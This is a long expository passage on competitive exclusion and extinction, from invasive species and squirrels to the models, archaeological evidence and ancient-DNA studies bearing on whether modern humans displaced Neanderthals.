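Disease accounts for few recorded extinctions. *Wildlife Mortality Investigation and Disease Research* cites a count of 724 extinctions, of which 25 (under 4 per cent) were linked to infectious disease, mostly on weak evidence. The true share may be higher, because *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (2024) argues that disease is hard to recognise when it acts together with other pressures. Squirrelpox, for example, went unidentified in Britain for about a century after grey squirrels arrived.

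For plants, the evidence that competition alone causes extinction is especially weak. In *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, Downey and Richardson (2016) found no conclusive example of a native plant that died out solely because of introduced plants, although these were listed among several causes for five extinct species. Gurevitch and Padilla looked at 602 declining native plants in the United States that introduced species were thought to threaten. Only 4 per cent faced introduced plants without also facing habitat damage or introduced grazing animals. Where weeds spread as native plants disappear, land clearing may have caused both changes.

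Timing raises similar doubts about the zebra mussel's role in the decline of North America's native freshwater mussels. It settles on their shells and may compete with them for food, but pollution, erosion, water diversion and harvesting were reducing their numbers long before it arrived in the mid-1980s. As of 2004, the zebra mussel had not caused any extinctions.

Steller's sea cow, a giant, kelp-eating relative of the manatee, may be the closest case to a complete extinction by exploitation competition. Blackburn and colleagues describe how people hunted sea otters, which eat sea urchins, and the urchins then multiplied and destroyed most of the kelp. The urchins deprived the sea cows of food without attacking them. But competition did not act alone, because people had removed the urchins' predator and also hunted the sea cows.

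### Could competitive extinctions still be on the way?

Perhaps competition does cause extinctions, but too slowly for many to have happened yet. The Red List data that Gurevitch and Padilla examined are compatible with this. Competition from introduced species was listed as a threat to 137 at-risk species, not far short of the 161 threatened by introduced predators and plant-eaters. If the listings are right, competition is harming many more species than it has so far driven extinct.

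The delay could be long, especially for slow-growing species. Suppose an invader makes a native population shrink at 8 per cent of its maximum growth rate, as happened to the losing goats on the island. A plant population that could double every year would fall from 10,000 individuals to one in about 170 years. A tree population that could grow by at most 2 per cent a year would take more than 5,000 years. Most introduced species arrived within the past few centuries, so the absence of extinctions among long-lived natives is weak evidence either way.

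*Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* models one way competition could drive native species extinct. In the model, native species coexist because good competitors are poor at colonising new ground and good colonisers are poor competitors. An introduced species can upset this balance if it has left its natural enemies behind and people keep bringing in more of it. It can then eliminate similar native species from an area after gradual shifts in how common each species is. This happens most readily when the environment is also changing in other ways.

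Ecologists could tell slow exclusion from lasting coexistence by tracking a native species once it is rare. Its decline should level off if the two species can coexist, but continue if it is being excluded, with too few young surviving to replace the adults. The native's continued presence is weak evidence of coexistence, since adult red squirrels can occupy a wood for years after the population there has stopped producing enough young. If exclusion is slow, old invasions should also have caused more losses than recent ones, and short-lived natives should disappear first.

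The available evidence is inconclusive. Gurevitch and Padilla note that strawberry guava has changed the mix of plants in Madagascar rainforest that people disturbed as long as 150 years ago, but has not eliminated any native plant species. Although 150 years is a long time for a herb, it may be shorter than a tree's lifespan.

A worldwide count of extinct species also misses populations that have already been lost. Ricciardi (2004) objected that a species typically has hundreds of genetically distinct populations and can lose many of them without appearing in the extinction statistics.

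### Local loss, refuges and extinction

Red squirrels survive in some British woods because the trees there favour them over grey squirrels. In the model of Howell and colleagues, a square kilometre of mixed, mostly broadleaf woodland can support 60 reds or 80 greys, and each grey takes up the room of 1.6 reds. Eighty greys take up the room of 128 reds, more than twice as many as the wood can support, so the reds disappear even without the virus. A square kilometre of conifers can support only 23 reds or 10 greys. Ten greys take up the room of 16 reds, which leaves room for 7, while 23 reds take up the room of about 14 greys, more than the conifers can support. The reds therefore exclude the greys, and the virus dies out because the squirrels are too sparse to sustain it.

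A refuge has to be large enough, though. When Howell and colleagues simulated a chequerboard of conifer and mixed woodland in two-kilometre squares, grey squirrels from the mixed woodland replaced the reds everywhere. With five-kilometre squares, reds survived in all the conifer blocks without the virus, but only in the corner blocks with it. In a single ten-kilometre conifer block, reds survived with or without the virus, though the virus reduced the area they occupied.

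Real refuges partly match this picture. Bryce, Johnson and MacDonald (2003), in *Can niche use in red and grey squirrels offer clues*, note that some red squirrels have persisted for long periods beside greys in mainly coniferous forest. In the model in *Conservation management within strongholds in the face of disease*, however, native populations go extinct unless someone controls the invader. According to *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* (2014), about 160,000 red squirrels remained in the United Kingdom, three-quarters of them in Scotland.

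The insects fared much the same. *A. chrysomphali* lost nearly all of its Californian range, and *A. lingnanensis* survived where the climate was milder. The yellow scale vanished from southern California, but according to notes on the study by DeBach and colleagues, in other countries it can live on plants where nobody has recorded the red scale. In the field record, competition most often causes local or regional loss, with survivors in refuges or elsewhere in the species' range. Competition alone rarely, if ever, drives a whole species extinct, and species with small ranges, such as those confined to one island, would be most at risk. The Neanderthals' range was far larger, so competition alone could have eliminated them only if modern humans had the advantage in every part of it where Neanderthals might have survived.

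## Could modern humans have displaced Neanderthals by outcompeting them?

According to Live Science, modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped in Europe for at least 2,600 years and perhaps 7,000. Over that long, a small disadvantage is enough to eliminate a population. An illustrative population of 10,000 Neanderthals would dwindle to one in 7,000 years if each 25-year generation were about 3 per cent smaller than the last. A band of 30 people would lose about one member per generation, which people at the time might not have noticed. For the same decline to happen in 2,600 years, each generation would have to be about 8.5 per cent smaller.

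It is harder to say what advantage modern humans had, and whether they had it everywhere. In *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, an early model from the 1990s, Flores put both populations in one niche and found that the Neanderthals' extinction seemed unavoidable. Chu (2022), in *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy*, explains that Flores gave the two populations equal fertility but the Neanderthals higher mortality. Those assumptions amount to Hardin's principle plus his axiom of inequality, so they nearly guaranteed the result. Chu also cites a 2011 comparison by Erik Trinkaus that found no difference in mortality between Neanderthals and early modern humans. Later researchers have tried to infer the advantage from archaeological evidence or explain how it could have arisen.

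### Reconstructing niches from sites and climate

*Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) asked whether climate could explain why the Neanderthals' range shrank. The paper treated each population's way of life, meaning its tools and settlement habits, as if it were a species, and inferred the conditions each one needed from the locations of its sites. It attributed three styles of stone tool to Neanderthals and one, the Aurignacian, to modern humans.

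"Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion" selected sites with distinctive tools and reliable radiocarbon dates from a database of about 1,300, and sorted them into three climate phases. The first was mostly mild and ran from 43,300 to 40,200 years ago. A severe cold phase followed until 38,600 years ago, and then a mild one until 36,500 years ago. A climate simulation supplied temperature and rainfall for each phase. A computer program then looked for rules that described the conditions at the sites, and mapped everywhere else in Europe that fit those rules.

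In the first two phases, the niches of the two populations overlapped broadly. In the third, Neanderthal sites lay only in Mediterranean regions with average temperatures of 6 to 14°C, while modern humans occupied most of central and southern Europe, at 0 to 15°C. Banks and colleagues then looked for places in the milder climate that followed the cold phase where conditions matched those Neanderthals had lived in during it. The suitable area was much larger than the one Neanderthals were using. Since climate did not explain the smaller range and modern humans were expanding at the time, they concluded that competition was responsible.

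This reasoning works only if the Neanderthals needed the same conditions in both phases, and there is little evidence that they did. Banks and colleagues checked whether the rules from the cold phase picked out the later Neanderthal sites, of which there were only five, better than chance would. The rules picked out three or four, depending on how strictly the researchers applied them. None of the three results in their table is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although the researchers report in the text that the projection was. The same test for modern humans used 24 sites and was easily significant.

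The dates of the five sites are also a problem. If Neanderthals disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, they were gone before the last phase began, so the sites are either older than their dates or not Neanderthal. Banks and colleagues warn that contamination often makes radiocarbon dates of this age too young. Their broader finding, that the two populations could live in much the same climates, depends less on those five sites, but it doesn't show that they lived on the same food.

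*Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* also provides evidence against the idea that Neanderthals declined simply because they lost habitat, since the area suitable for them stayed stable or grew while their numbers fell. But most of that period came before modern humans were established in Europe, so something else may already have been reducing the Neanderthal population.

The answer may also vary by region. In a 2026 study by Burke and colleagues, described by ScienceAlert, the core areas of the two populations overlapped in western Europe, and the researchers suggest that modern humans may have played a more active part there than elsewhere. In Iberia, where Banks and colleagues placed the last Neanderthals, a University of Cologne team simulated early, intermediate and late dates for the extinction. According to Archaeology Magazine, the two populations never met in most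 runs, which would have left little opportunity for competition.

### How a small group can displace a large one

The first modern humans in a region were probably outnumbered. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, asked how modern humans could still have displaced Neanderthals without being more intelligent. Their model adds a culture level to the Lotka-Volterra equations. Better tools and techniques raise the carrying capacity because people get more food from the same land. A larger population sustains more culture because more people can invent, remember and teach.

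Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano (2026), in *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion*, use a simplified version with numbers that are easy to follow. A square kilometre supports 20 people with a low level of culture and 50 with a high one. Both competition coefficients are 0.5, so each member of one population takes up half a place in the other. A population keeps its high culture only while it has more than 13 skilled people per square kilometre, and since half its members are skilled, it needs a density above 26. (These densities are not estimates for the Ice Age. Only the ratios between them affect the outcome.)

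Suppose that 5 modern humans per square kilometre, with a high level of culture, arrive among 20 Neanderthals per square kilometre with a low level. The land can support 50 modern humans per square kilometre. The newcomers fill 5 of those places and the Neanderthals take up another 10, so 35 are vacant and the newcomers multiply at 70 per cent of their maximum rate. The land can support only 20 Neanderthals per square kilometre. The Neanderthals already fill those 20 places and the newcomers take up the equivalent of another 2.5, so the Neanderthals decline. Once there are more than 40 modern humans per square kilometre, no places are left for Neanderthals.

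But 5 newcomers per square kilometre are too few to maintain a high culture for long. To keep their skills, they have to reach a density of 26 before those skills fade. If their numbers could double every 15 years without competition, reaching that density would take a little over 60 years, or about four generations. If the skills fade sooner, the land supports only 20 newcomers per square kilometre too, and the two populations settle at about 13 each. This helps to explain why Gilpin and colleagues found exclusion more likely when population changes faster than culture. They also found it more likely when the competition coefficients depend on the difference in culture, so that the more advanced group takes more from its rival as well as getting more from the land.

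With coefficients of 0.5, modern humans also need a culture that lets the land support more than twice as many of them as Neanderthals if they are to exclude the Neanderthals. If the land could support 35 modern humans per square kilometre instead of 50, the Neanderthals would survive at about 3 per square kilometre, a sixth of their original density. They would be marginalised but not excluded, like the goats on the island when the coefficients were 0.7.

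In Kumata and colleagues' spatial version of the model, modern humans start from one densely settled area and spread in two waves. In the first, they move into Neanderthal territory at low density and the populations coexist. In the second, the dense, skilled population follows and eliminates the Neanderthals. With the paper's illustrative values, the first wave travels about 0.96 kilometres a year and the second about 0.2. The populations would therefore coexist for about 3,900 years at a place 1,000 kilometres from the starting point, and for about 11,600 years at 3,000 kilometres. Only the shorter figure fits the overlap observed in Europe, although different values for movement or growth would change both.

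Geography can stop the second wave. People spread out as they leave a narrow corridor, and if their density falls below the threshold, their culture falls back to a lower level too. With the same values, a corridor less than about 29 kilometres wide lets the first wave through but blocks the second, so Neanderthals on the far side would survive. Kumata and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened at the Sinai Peninsula, where a technology for making small stone blades spread from the Levant but went no further into Africa. They also mention the mountains of northern Iberia, where the dates of the sites are in dispute.

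In the main version of the model, the two populations have the same growth rate, learning ability and threshold. Modern humans win because their population starts out dense and skilled. If Neanderthals had started that way, they would have won instead. The model explains how an advantage could spread, but not why modern humans had it. It also assumes that neither population can learn from the other. If Neanderthals had learned enough from modern humans to reach the high culture, both populations could have persisted at about 33 people per square kilometre.

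The model also doesn't require the displacement to be peaceful. Its competition coefficients cover driving people off as well as hunting the same deer. In Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016), Feldman said, "Presumably there was a lot of violence going on at that time," and pointed out that a hand axe can be used for destructive as well as constructive purposes.

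### Land, food and children

Economists have studied this question by modeling the choices of individual families. In Chu's model, two groups of hunter-gatherers share a fixed area of land. Each adult divides food between eating and raising children, so families with more food have more children. As a group grows, each member has less land to hunt on, so the group's growth slows.

How the groups divide the land decides whether both survive. If N₁ and N₂ are their populations and Z₁ and Z₂ their shares of the land, Chu assumes that

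Z₁/Z₂ = (N₁/N₂)^φ

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose modern humans outnumber Neanderthals by four to one and φ is 0.5. Modern humans then hold only twice as much land, so each Neanderthal has twice as much land as each modern human. The extra land means more food and more children, and this eventually stops the Neanderthals' decline. If φ is 1, land is always in proportion to numbers, so a shrinking group gets no such relief and the group with the lower growth rate dies out.

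The effect of φ is far from gradual. Suppose modern humans have a combined advantage of 5 per cent in producing food and turning it into children, and that land and labour matter equally in hunting. Chu's formula then gives these results:

| φ | Modern humans per Neanderthal in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 2.65 |
| 0.99 | About 17,000 |
| 1 | Neanderthals extinct |

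In the model, Neanderthals die out completely only when φ is exactly 1. But at 0.99, a continent with 17,000 modern humans would have room for only one Neanderthal, and a real population that small would soon disappear by chance. At 0.5, the same 5 per cent advantage barely matters. Chu doesn't estimate φ from archaeological evidence, so the model shows that extinction depends on φ but not whether φ was high enough. Chu also takes the formula for dividing land from economic research on conflict, so the model doesn't represent purely peaceful competition.

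In Chu's model, the losing group can eat better than the winners. If Neanderthals were stronger and better hunters, they could have lost only because they had fewer children, either because each child took more food to raise or because they ate more of their food themselves instead of using it to raise children. They would then have consumed more per head than modern humans until they went extinct. Chu finds this consistent with their heavier skeletons and larger brains, but those features could have other explanations.

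Weaker hunters could also win through trade. Chu describes a 2005 model by Horan and colleagues in which the group that hunts and gathers less efficiently normally dies out. When modern humans in the model could specialise and trade with one another, they overcame their biological disadvantage and drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Here too, the researchers gave the decisive ability to only one side.

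### Simulating the whole continent

The climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated how competition, interbreeding and climate change affected Neanderthals and modern humans across Eurasia. According to *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), a press release from his institute, the two simulated populations ate the same food, a small fraction of them interbred, and both moved as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. Timmermann could switch each process on or off and compare the result with archaeological and genetic data. Neither abrupt climate change nor interbreeding accounted for the extinction. The simulation produced a realistic extinction, between about 43,000 and 38,000 years ago, only when modern humans were much better at exploiting the available food.

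Timmermann assumed that the two populations competed for the same food. He inferred that modern humans had a large advantage because the simulation failed to match the record without one. He did not measure the advantage independently, for instance from hunting remains, so his evidence for it is the same extinction it is meant to explain. The press release lists better hunting, greater resistance to disease and higher fertility as possible sources of the advantage. Only better hunting is about getting food. Greater resistance to disease would have helped modern humans in the way squirrelpox helps grey squirrels.

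To support his case, Timmermann points out that Neanderthals had already survived more dramatic climate shifts than those around the time they vanished. That makes climate unlikely to be the sole cause, but a cold spell could still have wiped out a population that something else had already weakened.

At the time, the simulation didn't include the large animals that both populations hunted, though Timmermann's team was adding them. The omission matters because exploitation competition works through the food supply. *Modeling the disappearance of the Neanderthals using principles of population dynamics* (Roberts and Bricher, 2018) had included prey as a separate variable in a set of equations. Researchers can use these equations to compare competition for food with direct interference, disease, interbreeding and climate, alone or in combination. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in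 Europe* (2023) also relates the chances of coexistence to how many plant-eating animals the land could support.

In November 2026, a team led by the University of Cantabria in Spain published a much larger set of simulations in *Science Advances*. The team used data on climate and animal numbers to estimate how much food was available in Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago. It then used agent-based models to simulate individual bands of Neanderthals and modern humans under different conditions. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that the team sorted the runs with a classification tree, which repeatedly splits them into groups with similar outcomes. One branch contained 12,982 of the 15,520 runs, and in 98.2 per cent of those the last Neanderthal band disappeared before the run ended.

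Climate change often reduced the Neanderthals' food and numbers, but it rarely wiped them out unless the modern human population grew large. When there were few modern humans, Neanderthals survived in 98 per cent of cases, according to the Ukrainian news report *Почему исчезли неандертальцы* (Kaduk, 2026). Bands that could move around and stay in contact with others tended to last longer than isolated ones. *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (ABC Color, 2026) also emphasises that contact between groups protected them.

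Kaduk gives two ways in which modern humans might have caused the Neanderthals' extinction. They might have competed with Neanderthals for food, or they might have settled in places that cold or bad luck had emptied of Neanderthals, permanently preventing Neanderthals from reoccupying them. Because there were more modern humans, either mechanism could have worked even if they were no more intelligent than Neanderthals and had no better technology.

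The 98.2 per cent figure depends on which combinations of conditions the researchers simulated and how often they included each one, so it is not the probability that Neanderthals were bound to die out. It also counts any extinction before 27,000 years ago, even though the real Neanderthals disappeared some 12,000 years before that, so it can include runs in which the timing was badly wrong. An explanation based on population size also leaves open why modern humans became so numerous. They might have got more food from the land, raised more children, or kept arriving from elsewhere, and only the first is clearly better use of a shared resource.

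In other simulations, described in *Exploring Late Pleistocene hominin dispersals, coexistence and extinction with agent-based multi-factor models*, modern humans left Africa several times, but most of these movements only partly replaced the populations of Eurasia.

### From possible to actual

The models of competition disagree about which advantage let modern humans win. Gilpin and colleagues found that culture could make up for modern humans' small numbers. Timmermann needed modern humans to be better at getting food, while the Cantabria team needed only a large number of them. Neanderthals die out in all three models, so we can't use their disappearance to determine which is right. Competition may not even have been necessary. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, argue that small numbers alone could have caused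 the Neanderthals' extinction. However, Mediavilla (2026), in *New DNA study of Neanderthals bolsters suspicions of human-driven extinction*, reports genetic evidence against one version of that explanation.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) proposes a scale for sorting such results. A "how-possibly" model shows that a mechanism could produce an outcome. To be plausible, the model also needs evidence about the mechanism that could have counted against it. The paper's example is a simulation of a Puebloan society that uses tree-ring and soil data to limit the harvest, and anthropological studies to set the size and needs of households. By this standard, Gilpin and colleagues' model is a how-possibly model. Timmermann and the Cantabria team use evidence to constrain climate and food, but the evidence for the competitive advantage is much weaker.

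A model can match the data available at the time and still lead to a false conclusion. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* (2004) simulated the spread of modern humans through Europe, including competition with Neanderthals. It concluded that the two had interbred very rarely or never, and probably could not produce healthy offspring. People outside Africa are now known to have inherited about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (2026) follows this ancestry through later migrations.

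Researchers have tested competition more directly for a later encounter, between Europe's last hunter-gatherers and its first farmers. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) fits a version of the Lotka-Volterra equations to archaeological data from three cases. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (2025) uses genetic data to estimate a competition coefficient of about 0.2, meaning that the two groups shared perhaps a fifth of their resources. At that value, farmers would exclude hunter-gatherers only if the land could support more than five times as many farmers as hunter-gatherers. The same paper estimates that the farmers' effective population, a genetic measure of size, was three to seven times that of the hunter-gatherers. If this ratio is a fair guide to carrying capacity, the range includes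 the threshold of five, so it is unclear whether competition alone would have led to exclusion, even with much richer data than exist for Neanderthals.

The simulations show that competitive exclusion would have been enough to displace Neanderthals, given advantages that modern humans could plausibly have had, but not that this happened. Ecologists measured how little food *Paramecium* needed, but nobody can do that for Neanderthals, so evidence that modern humans had an advantage has to come from bones, tools and DNA.

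## What do ancient DNA and the rival explanations say about the Neanderthal decline?

Neanderthals also die out in models that give modern humans no advantage. In these models, the extinction results from small populations, a slightly low birth rate, chance or interbreeding. Like the competition models, they show what could have happened. Some also predict patterns in the genes of the last Neanderthals, and geneticists have begun to test these predictions.

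### Small numbers and bad luck

Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations without modern humans, using VORTEX, a program that conservation biologists use to estimate an endangered species' chances of survival. They gave the Neanderthals birth and death rates typical of recent hunter-gatherers. At those rates alone, the population grew by about 0.8 per cent a year. The researchers then added problems that small populations face. They tested starting populations of 50 to 5,000 people and ran each case ten times for 10,000 simulated years.

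Inbreeding is one such problem, because many harmful gene variants do damage only in a person who inherits them from both parents, which happens more often when the parents are related. When the simulated Neanderthals carried as many harmful variants as living people do, only groups of 50 were at risk of dying out. Even if all Neanderthals had lived in a hundred isolated bands of that size, extinction would have required every band to die out, and each had only about a one-in-ten chance of doing so. Vaesen and colleagues therefore thought inbreeding alone was an unlikely cause.

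A stronger candidate was the Allee effect, a fall in the birth rate when people are too few to find partners, hunt together or help with one another's children. The simulation used the formula

E = p₀N / (N + A)

where E is the share of women who give birth in a given year, N the population, p₀ the share who would give birth if numbers were no obstacle, and A the strength of the effect. With p₀ at a third, women have a child every three years. In a population of 1,000 with A at 301, the interval lengthens to about 3.9 years, and that was enough to end the population in all ten runs. The decline feeds on itself. By the formula, the interval would be 4.8 years once 500 people remained and 12 years once 100 remained.

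Among recent hunter-gatherers the interval ranges from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so four years is not unusual. But groups with intervals longer than four years have survived, perhaps because more of their children do. Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or modern humans. The simulation therefore shows how strong the effect had to be, but it is not evidence that the effect was that strong.

The timing is also hard to explain by bad luck. Genetic estimates suggest that the Neanderthal population had been small for roughly 400,000 years. If bad luck was equally likely to wipe it out at any point in that period, the chance of this happening during the 7,000 years or less that Neanderthals shared Europe with modern humans was under 2 per cent. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal bands and cutting them off from one another. They don't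 count this as competition for resources, although the newcomers would have been living on land that Neanderthals could otherwise have used.

### A slightly lower birth rate

Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) asked in *Living on the edge* how small a change could have driven a larger population extinct. They started with 35,000 women and girls in three linked regions and let birth and death rates vary at random from year to year. The starting rates kept the population steady on average. They then reduced births to the youngest mothers, aged 18 to 20, and ran 10,000 simulations of each case, counting the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000.

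| Cut in births to the youngest mothers | Chance of extinction | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | Not given |
| 2.7% | 53% | About 11,200 years |
| About 5% | 75% | About 7,100 years |
| 8% | 93% | About 4,800 years |

Even the 8 per cent cut makes each generation only about 1 per cent smaller than the last. The cut so often leads to extinction because the model, like Hardin's savings bank, leaves out any recovery in the growth rate as the population shrinks.

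Degioanni and colleagues report that a 5 per cent fall in infant survival would wipe out the Neanderthal population in 20 years. This result is not credible, because at the adult survival rates they used, more than half of the adults would still be alive after 20 years even with no births.

The model also does not explain why births fell. Degioanni and colleagues focused on young mothers because, in large mammals, their birth rate is among the first things to drop when food is short. A rival eating the same deer could have caused such a shortage, so the model is compatible with competition.

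### Replacement by luck

*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) includes modern humans in its model but gives them no advantage. Africa starts full of modern human bands, and Europe and the Levant start full of Neanderthal bands. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another band from the same region usually takes its territory. Occasionally, a band arriving from Africa takes it instead.

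In Kolodny and Feldman's model, Neanderthals always disappear eventually if migration runs only out of Africa. New migrants can replace modern humans who die out in Europe, but no migrants can replace the Neanderthals once their last band is gone. Kolodny and Feldman also tried migration in both directions, with ten times as many bands in Africa as in Europe. Even when equal numbers migrated each way, Neanderthals replaced modern humans in only about a tenth of the runs, because a larger population is less likely to lose its last band by chance.

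Kolodny and Feldman then checked whether luck could have worked fast enough. They assumed that the two populations overlapped for 12,000 years and that Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50. On those figures, they would reject luck as an explanation only if a territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years.

Chance alone takes much longer to replace the Neanderthals when there are more bands. In a version of the model where neighbours take over a dead band's territory, each territory changed hands a median of 28 times with 100 bands and 694 times with 500. Over 12,000 years, that is once every 430 years with 100 bands and once every 17 years with 500. Five hundred bands of 50 make 25,000 people, well within the usual estimates of 5,000 to 70,000 Neanderthals. It is hard to believe that bands died out and were replaced on every territory more than once a generation. If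 Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for 7,000 years or less, bands would have had to die out even more often.

The model still includes competition, since every band needs a territory and the number of territories is fixed. It drops Hardin's axiom of inequality, the assumption that one competitor must be at least slightly better, though Kolodny and Feldman don't claim that the two populations were equal. They argue that in small populations luck can outweigh a small advantage, so modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals even if the Neanderthals were slightly better adapted.

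If luck decided whether modern humans replaced Neanderthals, modern humans would sometimes have become numerous in Europe and then dwindled before their final rise. With a clear advantage, their numbers should instead have climbed steadily once they were established. In *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018) compared the two explanations on this pattern, starting conditions, speed and reliability, and found that the archaeological and genetic evidence fits an advantage far better. Kolodny and Feldman had warned that archaeologists could easily miss an early rise, because short-lived settlements leave few bones.

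### Absorption by interbreeding

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* models absorption as repeated rounds of immigration. If modern humans replace a share χ of a Neanderthal community's breeding adults in each round, the share of Neanderthal gene copies left after j rounds is (1 − χ)ʲ.

If two modern humans replace two of the 30 breeding adults in a Neanderthal community in each round, χ is 2/30. About half the Neanderthal gene copies remain after ten rounds, and about 0.5 per cent after 77. At that point, 99 per cent of people have two modern human copies of any given gene. If a round happens every 50 to 150 years, the process takes about 3,900 to 11,600 years. For it to take 10,000 to 30,000 years, which the paper considers a realistic period of contact, χ must be between 0.8 and 8 per cent.

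If this had happened widely, the last Neanderthals should have carried a lot of modern human DNA. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues looked for it and reported their results in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026). They collected genetic data from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France, most of them in the Meuse Basin, and could test ten late Neanderthals for recent mixing with modern humans.

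The test relies on the length of inherited stretches of DNA. A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human has long stretches from each parent, and these break into shorter pieces over later generations. These Neanderthals lived at most 500 generations after the first possible contact, so interbreeding should have left several modern human stretches longer than 1 centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance. The longest candidate measured 0.41 centimorgans. Counting earlier studies, geneticists have now examined the nuclear DNA of 16 Neanderthals who lived within the past 50,000 years and have found no recent modern human ancestor in any of them.

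A random sample of 16 late Neanderthals would include none with such ancestors about 1 per cent of the time if a quarter of the population had them, and about 19 per cent of the time if a tenth did. The actual sample isn't random, because so many of the bones come from one region, but it is still strong evidence against widespread dilution in that region.

Location may matter more than timing in explaining why the Neanderthals in Bossoms Mesa and colleagues' study had no recent modern human ancestors. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2025) dates the interbreeding that left Neanderthal DNA in all living non-Africans to about 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. The Neanderthals in the study lived between about 49,800 and 40,000 years ago, which overlaps with that period, so the dates do not explain the absence. Living people's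 Neanderthal DNA is slightly closer to that of a Neanderthal from Croatia than to that of one from Belgium, so most of the interbreeding probably happened outside northwestern Europe.

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* also suggests that the unmixed late Neanderthals came from rare, isolated communities. This explanation works only if every late Neanderthal tested so far came from such a community.

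Modern human groups could also have absorbed Neanderthals. All 13 modern humans from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. In Day (2026), *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, the anthropologist Chris Stringer suggests that Neanderthal groups were steadily losing fertile members to modern humans. Even if nobody starved, losing about one member per band each generation could have been enough to cause the decline, unless extra births made up the loss.

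But other explanations fit the same pattern. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest that the children of mixed couples may have grown up mostly among modern humans or survived less well in Neanderthal groups. DNA can show that a Neanderthal had children with a modern human, but not how many Neanderthals left their own people to do so.

### What the last Neanderthals' DNA shows about inbreeding

When parents are related, their child inherits some identical stretches of DNA from both. Long stretches point to recent inbreeding, because the stretches break up over the generations. Neanderthals from the Altai mountains in Siberia had many long stretches, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no such excess in a female Neanderthal from Goyet cave in Belgium, who lived about 45,000 years ago.

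Only her genome was complete enough for this test, so the result does not cover all 27 individuals. Day reports almost no mating between first cousins or closer relatives, but seems to confuse this result with another. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also checked whether the individuals were related to one another, and found no close relatives among those they could compare. That finding is only weak evidence about whether anyone's parents were related.

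Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also found no significant increase in harmful mutations between early and late Neanderthals. With so few genomes, they could have missed a modest increase, but the result counts against steady genetic decay as the main cause. It weakens Vaesen and colleagues' explanation less than headlines about inbreeding suggest, because they had already found that inbreeding was not enough to explain the decline. The Allee effect they propose requires a shortage of partners and helpers, which is less likely if groups were in regular contact, as the Goyet genome suggests. No one has tested directly for such a shortage.

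In Cockerill (2026), *Ancient DNA Reveals a Genetic Surprise in The Last Neanderthals*, Bossoms Mesa says the results don't rule out "demographic vulnerability". An outside expert points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The last Neanderthals in northwestern Europe had greater genetic diversity* that the results come from only one part of Europe. Iberia and Italy may have been different. In Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse*, Bossoms Mesa explains that remains from there are harder to test because DNA lasts better in colder places.

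The Goyet female may also have lived too early to show the final collapse. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) used mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, and found that the Neanderthals' effective population size fell rapidly from about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago. The estimate is rough because mitochondrial DNA is a tiny part of the genome.

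A collapse that fast would barely have affected overall genetic diversity. Each generation, a population loses 1/(2N) of its diversity, where N is its effective size. If N is 500, the population would lose only about 10 per cent over a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years. The last Neanderthals could therefore have been genetically healthy even as they were disappearing.

Fotiadou and colleagues also found signs of an earlier population decline. Twenty of the 22 late Neanderthals with usable mitochondrial DNA belonged to one maternal lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago. Its members probably spread from a refuge in southwestern France after a severe cold period. If so, Neanderthals had already recovered from very small numbers once, which makes it less likely that small numbers alone caused their extinction. The presence of modern humans was an obvious difference during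 the later decline, but a population can also survive one crisis by luck and die out in the next.

Some late Neanderthals may have been much more isolated than those at Goyet. In 2024 Slimak and colleagues described Thorin, a Neanderthal from Mandrin cave in the Rhône valley, whose lineage had apparently lived apart from other Neanderthals for tens of thousands of years. Direct dating makes him about 50,000 years old, but Fotiadou and colleagues' estimate from his mitochondrial DNA is about twice that. If the older date is right, he lived too early to show what the last Neanderthals were like. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found the same maternal lineage in a tooth from Couvin in Belgium, with a similar mismatch between genetic and radiocarbon dates. The two finds make it more plausible that an old lineage survived late, but they could also mean that genetic dating works badly for this lineage.

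### Was there violence?

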